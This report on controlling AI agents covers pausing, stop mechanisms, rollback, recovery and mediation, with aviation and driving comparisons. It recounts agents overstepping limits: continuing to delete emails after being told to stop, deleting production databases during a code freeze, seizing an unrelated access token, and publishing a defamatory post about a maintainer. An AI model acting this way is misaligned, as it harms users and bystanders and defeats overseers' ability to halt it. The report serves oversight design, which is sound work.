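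An authorised person should lift the block only after that. It makes sense to throttle the agent at first, letting it make one payment and confirming the result before returning it to full speed.

### Resuming without repeating an action

Many programs recover from an interruption by going back to the last saved point and running the next step again. This is safe if repeating the step has no further effect, in which case software engineers call the step "idempotent". Reading information is idempotent, and so is setting a supplier's credit limit to $10,000. But a step that raises the limit by $1,000 will raise it by $2,000 if it runs twice.

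Sending money is not idempotent by default, meaning that a repeated request sends the money again. Suppose the clerk pauses the agent to prevent a duplicate payment. The software has already saved the agent's state, and the agent has since sent a $900 payment but not received the bank's reply. The saved state lists the invoice as unpaid, so if the agent resumes from there, it pays the supplier another $900.

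The usual remedy is to give each payment a unique key before sending it. If the bank's system receives a second request with the same key, it returns the first result and moves no more money. The ordinary software around the agent should create and store this key. If the model writes a new request after the pause and the software attaches a new key, the bank will treat it as a new payment. Keys also can't catch the original $4,200 mistake, because invoices with different numbers would have different keys.

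Developers face the same problem when they use a tool like the one Epperson and colleagues built to rewind an agent's conversation. Rewinding the messages doesn't undo what the agent did outside the conversation, so an email it already sent may go out again. Canale and Soulis could reset their whole simulated shop, but a real company can't reset its bank, suppliers or customers.

### Letting unrelated work continue

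Software can hold a single action while the agent carries on with others. Suppose the clerk needs five minutes to check each of the day's 59 flagged payments. Pausing the whole agent for every check would leave it idle for four hours and 55 minutes of an eight-hour day. If the software holds only the flagged payment, the agent can keep paying other suppliers while the clerk works.

When a clerk holds one of an agent's payments, the software should also hold every step that depends on that payment and let the rest continue. To do this, it needs a record of which steps depend on which. Payments to two different suppliers are usually independent, but the confirmation email to a supplier depends on the payment to that supplier, and the end-of-day report depends on all the payments.

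Shared resources can create less obvious dependencies. If the company's account has $10,000 and the agent has to make $12,000 of payments, holding one payment changes which others the account can cover. Two steps that are independent in the plan may also affect the same file. Herrmann puts interventions with side effects on other processes at the highest of six levels of mental effort, and a simple interruption at the first. This ranking comes from a theory of how people plan and regulate their actions and has no tests of its own, but it suggests that software should work out the dependencies instead of leaving them to a hurried clerk.

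The right scope for a pause also depends on the suspected cause. If supplier A made a clerical error, holding supplier A's payment is enough. If the agent can't recognise a duplicate when the invoice numbers differ, every payment could have the same problem, and the clerk has good reason to pause them all. At 10:40 the clerk may not know which is the cause. A reasonable compromise is to hold the suspicious payment, throttle the others, and widen the pause if a second case turns up.

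### Why the control must sit outside the model

An agent may keep acting after its user tells it to stop. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case involving a director of alignment research at Meta. She was using OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, when it began deleting emails from her Gmail inbox. She repeatedly told it to stop, but it carried on. She couldn't halt it from her phone and had to end the process at her computer. By then, the agent had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails. This appears to be the inbox incident that Yan recounts, in which the researcher had told the agent to confirm before acting.

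Wang and colleagues don't establish why her messages failed. A typed "stop" can fail because the software doesn't pass it to the model until the current turn ends, or because the model receives it and requests another action anyway. Ending the process on the computer avoids both problems because it works whether or not the model receives or follows the message. If she could have done this from her phone, she might have saved many of the emails.

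In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a company's production database, which its live service relied on. The company's founder had already placed an explicit freeze on code and actions, and had repeatedly told the agent not to change anything. The founder learned of the deletion only after it was complete. The agent then produced a message admitting that it had acted without permission.

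This message is more model output, and it doesn't explain why the agent ran the commands. It does show that the agent could describe the freeze accurately after breaking it, so another reminder in the instructions would have been a weak defence. Wang and colleagues argue that a prohibition in a prompt is a request the agent weighs against others, not a real boundary. A freeze in the surrounding software would have removed the agent's permission to write to the production database, so the deletion command would have failed whatever the model wrote.

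Both cases lacked what specialists call "interruptibility". It means that people can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent can't tamper with the means of doing so. Developers are supposed to build these mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop, as privileges of the system it runs on. This separation is more important because a sufficiently capable agent may resist being interrupted. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government regulator, recommended that kill switches and other critical safeguards for OpenClaw run on a separate control layer that the agent can't change.

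Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC gave similar advice in a blog post published on August 20, 2026, after several incidents in which AI models had taken unsanctioned actions. Formal guidance will replace this interim advice. The agency tells organisations not to rely on prompts alone, and says they should always be able to "pull the plug" and halt an agent immediately. Turner reports that this may take more than ending the AI process. The NCSC also wants controls that can quickly restrict network access and interrupt the agent's communication with its underlying model.

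These measures are separate because an agent consists of several connected parts. If the company cuts the connection to the model, the agent can't choose any new actions, but a script it has already started may keep running. If the company ends the main process on its own computer, a job the agent scheduled on a cloud service may still start. Blocking the network keeps all the software on that computer from reaching the bank, but it also blocks replies about payments already sent. The company can also withdraw the agent's credentials, such as its passwords and access keys. This is much easier if the agent has its own identity, as the NCSC recommends, because the company can then lock it out without locking out an employee.

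Someone has to know all these routes before an emergency. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, tell companies that provide agents to make an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems. The inventory is meant for legal compliance, but an operator could also use it to see which connections to cut. They also say that an agent's privileges should be minimised by something outside the generative model.

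The person on duty also needs permission to use these controls. In Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, Harshil Parikh of the software-security company Checkmarx says someone must be able to stop an agent "without a meeting". The NCSC suggests running agents during office hours at first, when more people are available, and moving to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. During the office-hours period, a company can test its stop button by having the agent send dummy payments, pressing stop, and counting how many payments still go out.

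### What 695 incidents can show

The OpenClaw and Replit cases come from a collection of 695 incidents compiled by Wang and colleagues. They searched 3,754 records in two public databases of AI incidents for the names of known agent products, an "agentic" tag, and the words "agent" or "bot" in titles. This produced 979 records, including 29 duplicates. They checked the remaining 950 against press reports and other linked sources, and removed 255 that didn't involve an agent, caused no actual failure, or had nothing to do with the interaction between an agent and people.

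They then developed 12 types of failure by reading the cases and repeatedly revising their categories. Two researchers independently sorted 139 of the incidents into these types, and their agreement was good. Autonomy was low in 453 incidents, meaning that a person took part in each of the system's contributions. In the other 242, the system took the lead, and people delegated the task, approved proposals or watched. Four of the 12 types concern halting an agent or repairing the damage.

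| Type of failure | What went wrong | Incidents | High-autonomy incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient control | Users couldn't easily pause, redirect or constrain the agent | 81 | 36 | Replit's agent deleted a database during a freeze |
| No timely intervention | People could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it before it took effect | 60 | 54 | A financial firm's agent exported 45,000 customer records with no approval step |
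| Intervention or handoff failure | Someone tried to stop the agent or hand the task to a person, but people didn't regain control | 42 | 17 | An OpenClaw agent kept deleting emails |
| No effective repair | The people affected couldn't undo the action, correct it or get a proper remedy | 42 | 20 | Google's Antigravity agent deleted a drive partition while clearing a cache |

One incident can belong to several types, so these numbers can't be added together. They also aren't rates of occurrence, because neither database records how many times people used agents without an incident. Insufficient control appears in about 12% of the collection, but this doesn't mean that 12% of agents are hard to control or that users lose control in 12% of runs.

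The databases depend on what people notice and report. Wang and colleagues warn that they may over-represent severe cases, consumer products and English-language stories, and that failures companies catch internally rarely appear. This reliance on reports also biases the evidence on whether interventions work. If the OpenClaw agent had obeyed the first message, there would probably have been no incident to report. The collection therefore shows that stop commands can fail, but not how often they succeed.

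Wang and colleagues' search also missed cases. They checked a random sample of 280 records it had left out and found that 23 belonged in the collection. At that rate, about 230 of all 2,775 left-out records would belong. All 23 fitted the existing categories, so the list of failure types seems more reliable than the counts.

Many of the systems are also quite different from the agents described here. The 81 cases of insufficient control include a Bing chatbot that kept declaring its love for a journalist, and an Alexa speaker in Germany that played loud music at 2 a.m. while its owner was away, until the police entered the flat and unplugged it. The high-autonomy column is more relevant to the payments agent, but it combines cases where a user approved the plan beforehand with cases where the user saw only a summary afterwards.

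Of the 60 cases in which nobody had time to intervene, 54 involved high autonomy. That fits the idea that an agent can finish a harmful action before control returns to a person. However, the high-autonomy cases mostly come from later years, so newer products and changes in news coverage may explain part of the pattern. The underlying reports can also be disputed. Wang and colleagues include the Kiro outage, for example, but Amazon disputes that the agent was to blame.

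The collection is more useful for finding design faults than for measuring risk. Wang and colleagues observe that users who regained control generally did so from outside the interface they had used to direct the agent, through a second device, an administrator or, in the Alexa case, the police. They also found few controls between letting an agent run and switching it off entirely. The design company Figma, for example, disabled its whole Make Design feature when it discovered that the tool kept reproducing Apple's weather app. A company can check its own system for both faults before anything goes wrong.

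### Undoing what the agent has done

If the clerk notices the duplicate invoice at 11:05 instead of 10:40, the bank has already paid the $4,200 into the supplier's account. Stopping the agent may prevent the next wrong payment, but the company still has to ask the bank to recall this one, ask the supplier to return it, or agree to deduct it from a later bill. These are new actions that compensate for the payment without exactly restoring the earlier situation, and most need somebody else's cooperation.

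Other actions are even harder to compensate for. Wang and colleagues describe an Australian telecommunications company whose incident-management bot kept sending technicians out by mistake while staff tried to stop it. By the time staff regained control, technicians were already on the road, and halting the bot didn't call them back. In another case, an agent exploring a gym's booking system removed a different member from a waiting list and couldn't restore the person's place. That member had no connection with the agent or its user, and no way to pause the agent.

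Rollback works best on systems that keep earlier versions. Programmers use version control to return code to an earlier state, and database administrators can restore a saved copy. Google Cloud has proposed "agent undo stacks", which group related actions so that people can reverse them as a unit. This helps when an agent has changed several records for one purpose, because reversing only some of the changes could leave them inconsistent.

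Restoring one system can also make its records inconsistent with those of other systems. Suppose the company discovers one wrong payment at 10:00 and the clerk restores its ledger to the 9:00 copy. The agent made about 125 payments in that hour, and the bank has already sent the money, but the restored ledger lists those invoices as unpaid. If the agent resumes without comparing the ledger with the bank's records, it will pay them all again, which could cost the company far more than the original error.

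The saved copy also has to survive the agent's actions. Google's Antigravity agent used a deletion command that bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed. A Cursor coding agent deleted a company's production database and its volume-level backups in about nine seconds. Backups are therefore much safer where the agent's credentials don't work. Wang and colleagues conclude more broadly that reversibility depends on what the agent has permission to do, so an "undo" button added to the screen afterwards can't provide it. For the payments agent, the company could have the bank hold every payment for two hours. That would make many mistakes reversible, but every supplier would receive their money two hours later.

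### Agents that repair their own damage

An agent may be able to do some of the repair itself. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what people want from such repairs. They used a language model to write 775 scenarios in which a computer-using agent had caused harm, and to propose recovery plans. Twenty people with programming skills compared pairs of plans and explained their choices. From these explanations, Li and colleagues drew up eight criteria, including speed, focus, thoroughness, the likelihood of success, and whether the plan would cause new harm.

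A larger group then rated and compared 1,130 pairs of plans. They tended to prefer fast, narrowly targeted plans, even if they were less thorough or did less to prevent the problem from happening again. Preferences also depended on context. For example, communication and respect for the user's choices mattered more in scenarios about mental-health support. But when two people rated the same pair, they often disagreed. Their agreement score was 0.15, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A company therefore can't assume that everyone affected by a mistake will want the same repair.

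Li and colleagues used the judgements to train a small AI model to choose among ten recovery plans. They tested it on BackBench, a set of 50 tasks on a simulated desktop computer. In one task, an agent had posted a spreadsheet of sensitive employee information in a company-wide chat channel instead of the accounting team's private one. The agent deleted the message, checked that only the accounting team could open the file, shared it again in the right channel, and told the people concerned what had happened. This repair was sensible, but in a real company, anyone who had already opened the spreadsheet would still know what was in it.

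Human judges compared complete recovery attempts by three systems, all built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. Li and colleagues estimated from these choices that people would prefer the system with the trained plan-chooser to the unaided model 67% of the time. The figure was 61% for the system that chose its plan using the written criteria. The advantage was clearest when the agent had only 15 steps to make the repair instead of 50, which suggests that choosing a good plan matters more when there are fewer steps in which to correct a bad one.

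The study measured which repair people liked better, and a preferred repair may still leave much of the damage in place. The 50 tasks cover only about 25 different situations, because each situation appears once with each step limit. Li and colleagues told the agent that harm had occurred, so the results provide little evidence about whether it would notice harm by itself. The payments agent wouldn't have noticed the duplicate invoice, since it reported no errors. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that some harm is irreversible, and that relying on recovery could weaken the incentive to prevent mistakes.

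Recovery actions need supervision too, because they use the same tools that caused the harm. An agent trying to correct a duplicate payment might deduct $4,200 from the wrong supplier's next bill. The clerk should approve the correction before it takes effect, ideally after seeing the bank's record of both payments.

Preferring quick, targeted plans is understandable but risky. For the duplicate invoice, the quick plan is to ask the supplier for $4,200 back. A more thorough plan would also search earlier payments for other pairs that cite the same purchase order, and change how the agent checks for duplicates. If the company does only the quick plan and lets the agent resume, the next supplier who sends an invoice twice under different numbers will also get paid twice.

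## Mediators who settle conflicts over what an agent should do

The supplier may refuse to return the second $4,200 because there really were two deliveries. While the two companies argue, a mediator has to decide what the agent should do and who has the final say.

### Four kinds of conflict

The supplier's complaint is a conflict between an agent's user and an outsider. Outsiders usually can't access the agent's controls and may not know who runs it.

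An observer and a validator can also disagree. If the observer pauses a payment that the validator has already approved, the software needs a rule for whether the approval still counts. Two users may give one agent incompatible instructions, as when the treasurer wants to hold all payments until Friday and the purchasing manager wants a key supplier paid today. Two agents can clash because they act for different principals, which may be people or organisations. The supplier's collection agent may keep demanding money that the company has told its payments agent to withhold, and neither company can give orders to the other's agent.

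A mediator steps in while the outcome is still open, and may have to settle which instructions the agent follows from then on. Approval, by contrast, concerns one proposed action, and an appeal reviews whether a finished decision was right.

Researchers have studied mediators far less than observers or validators. They have counted the dangerous commands people approve and the defects they miss, but there seem to be no comparable results for mediators. In most recent experiments on mediation, an AI system mediates between people. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) put human sellers into a dispute with a buyer and assigned them no mediator, an AI mediator or a human mediator recruited online. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) compared how well an AI and a human mediator prepared people for a conflict between roommates. Neither experiment tests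 whether a person can settle a dispute over who may direct an agent.

Public opinion could help decide what outsiders should be able to demand. Cheng and colleagues describe plans by Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab to hold forums in North America and India on the safeguards people want from agents, but report no findings. For now, the case for any particular procedure rests on design proposals and experience in other fields.

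### From complaint to ruling

The mediator should first put the disputed action on hold. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes an "escalate" operation that sends the decision to a higher authority, such as a person or a more authorised agent, and suspends the agent until that authority responds. If the dispute is over a payment, it would be better to hold only that payment and the steps that depend on it. The company should also set a deadline and name a deputy, or the payment could wait for days while the mediator is on holiday.

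Next, the mediator hears each side. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) draws on earlier research that places a debate between the explanation and the judgement, so that others can question the explanation. In the invoice dispute, the supplier might produce two delivery notes, and the clerk might point out that both invoices cite the same purchase order. Each should be able to answer the other's evidence. The agent's trace can show which records it read.

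The mediator then works out whose authority covers the question. Warehouse staff can say how many deliveries arrived, the purchasing manager can say what the company ordered, and the treasurer decides when money leaves the account. This step may end the dispute. If the warehouse recorded only one delivery, the purchasing manager's seniority over the clerk doesn't matter.

After deciding, the mediator records the ruling and the reasons. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes a standard way to do this. In its example, a customer-support agent drafts a reply and suggests a credit above its limit. A reviewer edits the wording, changes the amount and gives goodwill as the reason. The new amount exceeds a second limit, so another reviewer joins the discussion before a second agent issues the credit. The log keeps the first reviewer's exact changes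 and reason, so an auditor can reconstruct the case weeks later.

CHAP also distinguishes a person who declines to decide from one who never answers. This would let a mediator with a stake in the outcome pass the case on without the software treating the refusal as a timeout. CHAP is a draft specification with working software, but there is no evidence yet that it leads to better rulings.

Finally, the mediator tells everyone affected what will happen. Cranefield and Oren list four possible remedies: correcting the error, penalising those responsible, paying compensation, and preventing a repeat. If the warehouse finds a second delivery, the company should release the money, perhaps add a late fee, and change the rule that treats two invoices on one purchase order as duplicates. The mediator also needs to tell the clerk the result, or the same argument will recur with the next such invoice.

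### Settling disagreements by vote

A voting rule can settle some disagreements between validators without a mediator. *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (2026) simulated several such rules with three validators. When each validator was right only half the time and all three had to approve, they refused 87.6% of tasks, including 38.5% that were escalated to someone else for a decision. Accepting any single approval reduced refusals to 52.5% and escalations to 2.8%.

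Real validators should be right more often than a coin toss. Suppose three clerks review the day's 59 flagged payments, and each independently judges 90% of them correctly. They will disagree about 27% of the payments, or about 16 a day. Requiring all three to approve would block about 13 of the roughly 50 good payments. Requiring only one approval would let through two or three of the nine bad ones. Requiring a majority would block only one or two good payments a day and let through about one bad payment every four days.

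A majority vote seems a sensible default, although clerks who see the same misleading screen will often make the same mistake. But it is a poor way to settle a question of authority, since two clerks shouldn't be able to outvote the treasurer on when money may leave the account.

### Two users of one agent

If nobody has decided which user takes precedence, the model may end up choosing. Yang, Zhu and colleagues tested 26 models on conflicts between users in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026). In one example, a chief executive tells the agent to halt the development of new models, while an engineer tells it to continue and post updates on a personal blog. The test counted an answer as correct if the agent put the company's interests and the more senior person's instruction first.

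Nearly all the models carried out instructions less accurately when users disagreed. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 94.2% to 86.8%, and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 86% to 62%, while GLM-5.3 lost only three points. Newer versions weren't always better. On a 100-point measure of choosing the right instructions, GPT-5.1 scored 94.5 and GPT-5.4 only 74.4. A company that upgrades its agent's model could therefore unknowingly change whose instructions the agent follows when employees disagree.

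The scenarios were artificial, and they tested whether a model could follow a hierarchy, not whether it reached a fair result. Yang and colleagues say they aren't recommending their hierarchy. They want authority to come from explicit rules about ownership, delegation and consent, and users to be able to contest the agent's decisions. This seems right, since seniority alone would let a finance director overrule warehouse staff about what arrived on a truck.

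Agents are also unreliable go-betweens. When Yang and colleagues had models arrange meetings among people with different schedules, the best model succeeded 80.1% of the time. An older model, Llama-3-70B, announced an agreement even though a participant had reported a conflict. A mediator should therefore confirm any settlement directly with each side. Mediators also need to be careful with confidential information. In tests where some users tried to extract protected data, Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth.

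### The Überlingen collision

Some conflicts leave no time for a hearing, so people must agree in advance which instruction takes precedence. In a well-documented example from aviation, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev 154 passenger aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany on the night of 1 July 2002, killing all 71 people on board.

Both aircraft had TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend. The two systems coordinate their first instructions so that one crew climbs and the other descends. Germany's air accident investigator, the BFU, reconstructed the last minute in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

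| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; the Tupolev crew is already starting down |
| 33 | A Tupolev pilot points out the instruction to climb; the captain replies that the controller is guiding them down |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
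| 13 | The Boeing crew reports its TCAS descent, but the controller doesn't notice the message |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |

The controller didn't know that TCAS had contradicted him, because the system didn't send its instructions to the ground. When the Boeing crew reported its descent, another aircraft was calling him at a second workstation. He was working alone while his colleague rested, and maintenance had disabled a visual warning that would have alerted him about two and a half minutes before the collision. Unclear precedence was only part of the problem, since the BFU named the staffing arrangements among the causes.

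The rules on precedence were still badly confused. Under international guidance, pilots were to use their best judgement. The Tupolev's manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions, whereas the Boeing's operator based its training on clear American guidance about responding to TCAS. There had also been a warning in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines aircraft, carrying 677 people, missed each other by 35 feet after a controller contradicted TCAS (Albright, 2012, *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*).

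The BFU concluded that the controller's instruction, though late, would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. Either source of instructions could have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had followed it. The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. Three months after the collision, the BFU recommended that pilots obey TCAS even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would be too dangerous.

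An organisation that runs agents needs a rule for whose decision takes precedence, and that rule has to cover everyone whose actions affect the outcome. If an observer's pause overrides a validator's approval, the validator needs to see the pause, or they may keep approving payments, believing the payments are going out. When two companies' agents deal with each other, a rule that only one company has adopted may not help. The companies could agree in their contract that a disputed payment stays on hold and that both agents stop acting on it until a person decides.

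People also need practice following the rule. In a post on a pilots' forum, Squawk7777 (2013) quotes the Swiss investigation of a near collision close to Bern in June 2011. One crew followed TCAS at first, then switched to the controller's instructions. The aircraft came within 50 feet of each other vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally.

The comparison with software is limited because an aircraft can't stop in mid-air. A payment can usually wait, so a company can let "hold" override "go" until a mediator has looked at the case. The Tupolev crew had no equally safe default, because descending was safe only if the Boeing didn't descend too.

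Überlingen also doesn't show that automatic warnings should generally outrank people. TCAS does one narrow job, and the BFU judged that pilots have no better basis for a decision after a TCAS instruction to climb or descend. Most flags in the payments example are false, and a clerk with the delivery records may have much more information than the monitor. The pilots all wanted to avoid a collision, whereas a supplier and a customer may want opposite outcomes. A precedence rule for their agents partly determines who bears the loss, so it has to be fair as well as clear.

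### When a ruling has to bind

In ordinary legal usage, a mediator helps people reach an agreement and an arbitrator imposes a decision. Someone who mediates a conflict over an agent may need to do both. Advice is enough when the parties can change the agent's instructions themselves and a short delay does little harm. For example, the treasurer and the purchasing manager may only need someone to show them there is enough cash to pay the key supplier today.

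A mediator needs binding power when one side controls the agent and benefits from delay. If the ruling is only advice, a company in a payment dispute with a supplier can ignore it and keep the money. The mediator also needs binding power when a deadline is close and the parties can't agree, because otherwise the outcome depends on the agent's default setting.

A company's mediator should be able to bind the company's agent but not the supplier, because the company pays the mediator. The supplier must remain free to reject the ruling and go to court. For large contracts, the two companies could name an outside mediator in advance and state which of the agents' actions that person may stop.

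### The maintainer with nobody to complain to

A mediator can't help an outsider who has no way to reach one. In February 2026, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to Matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. It was responding to an issue labelled "Good first issue" (Willison, 2026). Shambaugh, one of the project's volunteer maintainers, explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that he rejected the change. The project required a human who could show that they understood any new code.

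The agent then published a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice and insecurity. It had searched the web for personal information about him, and the post presented invented details as fact.

Shambaugh could reply to the agent on GitHub, the site that hosts the project, but the agent was the other party to the dispute. It ran on OpenClaw, which people install on their own computers, so no central company could shut it down. He didn't know who had deployed it, so he wrote a public post asking that person to contact him.

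The operator eventually came forward anonymously. In a follow-up post, *The Operator Came Forward*, Shambaugh quotes the operator as saying they usually replied "you respond, dont ask me" when the agent reported comments on its work. When it reported the backlash over its attack, the operator only told it to act more professionally. The operator had therefore heard about the dispute and left the agent to handle it. The agent kept running for six days after the attack.

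This account may not be true. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without the operator directing or approving it, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. A complaints channel that leads only to the operator might have worked in the first case, if the operator had been willing to act, but would have been useless in the second because the complaint would have gone to the person behind the attack.

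It was fairly simple to work out who had authority. Matplotlib's maintainers alone decide which code they accept. The operator could decide what went on the agent's blog, but false claims about a named person also affect that person. A mediator could have ordered the post taken down and blocked further posts about Shambaugh while he responded. Instead, the agent published an apology and left the attack online.

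GitHub may have been the best-placed mediator, since the agent used it for its code, comments and blog. A platform like this could require every agent account to have a contact person, forward complaints to that person without revealing their identity, and suspend the account if nobody answers by a deadline. A complaint could also put the agent's posts about the person complaining on hold until someone has reviewed them. It shouldn't automatically halt the whole agent, because anyone annoyed by a useful agent could then shut it down. These rules would protect people only on platforms that adopt them, and an operator could still move the blog elsewhere.

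Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down and asked GitHub not to delete its account, so that a public record would remain. The account later became inactive. A platform can suspend an account to stop further harm while preserving the evidence, which the person affected may need for a later complaint.

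## How fast people can respond

A rule about whose decision takes precedence only helps if that person can act in time. An intervention has five steps. Somebody has to notice a problem, understand it, decide what to do and send an instruction, and then the agent or the system it is using has to halt. The intervention prevents the harm only if

noticing + understanding + deciding + signalling + halting < response window

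Suppose a monitor flags the second $4,200 payment at 10:40, and the bank will release the money at 11:00. The clerk takes three minutes to notice the flag, four to compare the invoices, one to decide and three to reach the bank, which needs two more to cancel the payment. The whole response takes 13 minutes, leaving seven to spare. If the clerk first spends eight minutes finishing other flags, it takes 21 minutes, one minute too long to stop the payment.

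Because the steps add up, speeding up one of them may achieve little. In the incidents Wang and colleagues collected, a better stop button might have helped the people who tried to halt an agent and failed. Where nobody had time to step in, people needed either an earlier warning or harm that took effect more slowly.

### The nine-second deletion

In April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. Crane, the company's founder, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a credentials problem. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It searched for an access token that would allow the deletion and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web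 domains, without realising that it also allowed deletions.

The agent then sent a single request to Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database. Railway's system carried it out without requiring confirmation. According to Crane, deleting the database and the backups stored with it took nine seconds.

An observer would have had almost no chance of stopping this. The request identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, so the observer would have had to look it up to learn that it held live data. Stopping the agent after it sent the request probably wouldn't have helped either, just as pausing the payments agent doesn't cancel a payment the bank has accepted. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, which is quick for a person, but ten minutes is more than 60 times as long as the deletion took.

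The search for a token was an earlier sign of trouble, because a task in a test environment shouldn't need a credential made for something else. Crane doesn't say how long the search lasted, so a person might not have had time to act on a flag. Software could have refused the token immediately.

PocketOS first had to fall back on a three-month-old backup, and Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported a 30-hour outage. Railway eventually recovered the data. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account of the incident, Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable and that Railway also keeps off-site copies in case of disaster. The harm was therefore more reversible than it looked, but the rental companies still spent a Saturday without their booking records.

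### Taking over from an automated car

Some of the best measurements of how quickly people can step in come from research on automated driving. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. In each study, a car drove itself until a warning sounded or something happened on the road, and researchers measured how long the driver took to brake, steer or press a button.

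The studies reported 520 average times for different conditions, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had little reason to hurry. Across the studies, drivers generally took longer when they had more time.

Distraction slowed drivers' responses. Holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds on average, during which a car travelling at 45 miles an hour covers about 88 feet. Watching or reading something hands-free added only 0.29 seconds. Practice made drivers about a second faster the second time they took over.

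These averages are somewhat optimistic. They generally leave out people who never reacted, and nearly all the studies used simulators. They also measure the time to the driver's first action, which may have been the wrong one. Some studies found that drivers under time pressure reacted quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard.

Taking over an automated car is easier when an alarm signals that something needs attention now. Without one, the driver has to keep checking the road and decide at each moment whether anything is wrong. In one review, experiments that compared the two directly found that drivers took over 0.58 seconds sooner on average when they received a takeover request. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, associates alerts with takeover times 64.7% shorter. Both reviews show a benefit, but its size remains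 unclear. Even the unprompted drivers had an obvious event to react to, such as an obstacle in the lane, whereas the first sign of an agent's mistake may be one line in a long trace.

Someone supervising an agent will usually need much longer than 2.72 seconds. A driver can see the road and mostly has to choose between braking and steering, while the payments clerk has to find and read two invoices. The driving figures are therefore more useful as a lower limit. If an agent can do serious harm within three seconds of the first sign of trouble, a company shouldn't rely on a person to prevent it, even if an alarm alerts them.

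### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber automated test car hit and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

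The car's software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict her path. It detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

Uber had designed the software to delay emergency braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. The company worried that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. The software alerted the operator only 0.2 seconds before impact, rather than when the delay began, and she began to steer with 0.02 seconds left.

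Earlier in the trip, the system had warned the same operator that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later, close to the average in the simulator studies. Given that response time, an alert 0.2 seconds before impact came too late to help.

The alert gave the operator a fifth of a second to respond, but she would have had several seconds if she had been watching the road. She had looked down towards the centre console for about five of the last six seconds before the crash, and her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

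The car, a Volvo, came with its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements. Its braking would have started 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided the crash in 17 of them. In the other three, the car would have hit her at less than 10 miles an hour. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have done worse. Still, software that is ready to brake can respond usefully in 1.4 seconds, while most people who first have to look up need longer.

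### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

People can also fail when they have plenty of time to react. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million because of a software error. The error lasted about 45 minutes, roughly a thousand times the average takeover time in a car. The US Securities and Exchange Commission describes the case in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

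Knight had installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to the market. A technician missed the eighth, which still held old code that no longer tracked when an order had been filled. When 212 small customer orders reached that server, it kept sending new orders for the same shares, resulting in over 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

Starting at about 8:01 a.m., nearly an hour and a half before the market opened at 9:30 and the harm began, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them, so nobody used the extra time to respond.

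Senior staff at Knight noticed large positions building up when the market opened. Their monitoring tool didn't show each account's limits, ran late when trading was heavy and couldn't stop orders. The account collecting the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to any control that would halt trading. By the end, the firm held unintended positions of about $6.65 billion, counting purchases and short sales together. At the average rate, it would have passed the $2 million limit in about a second.

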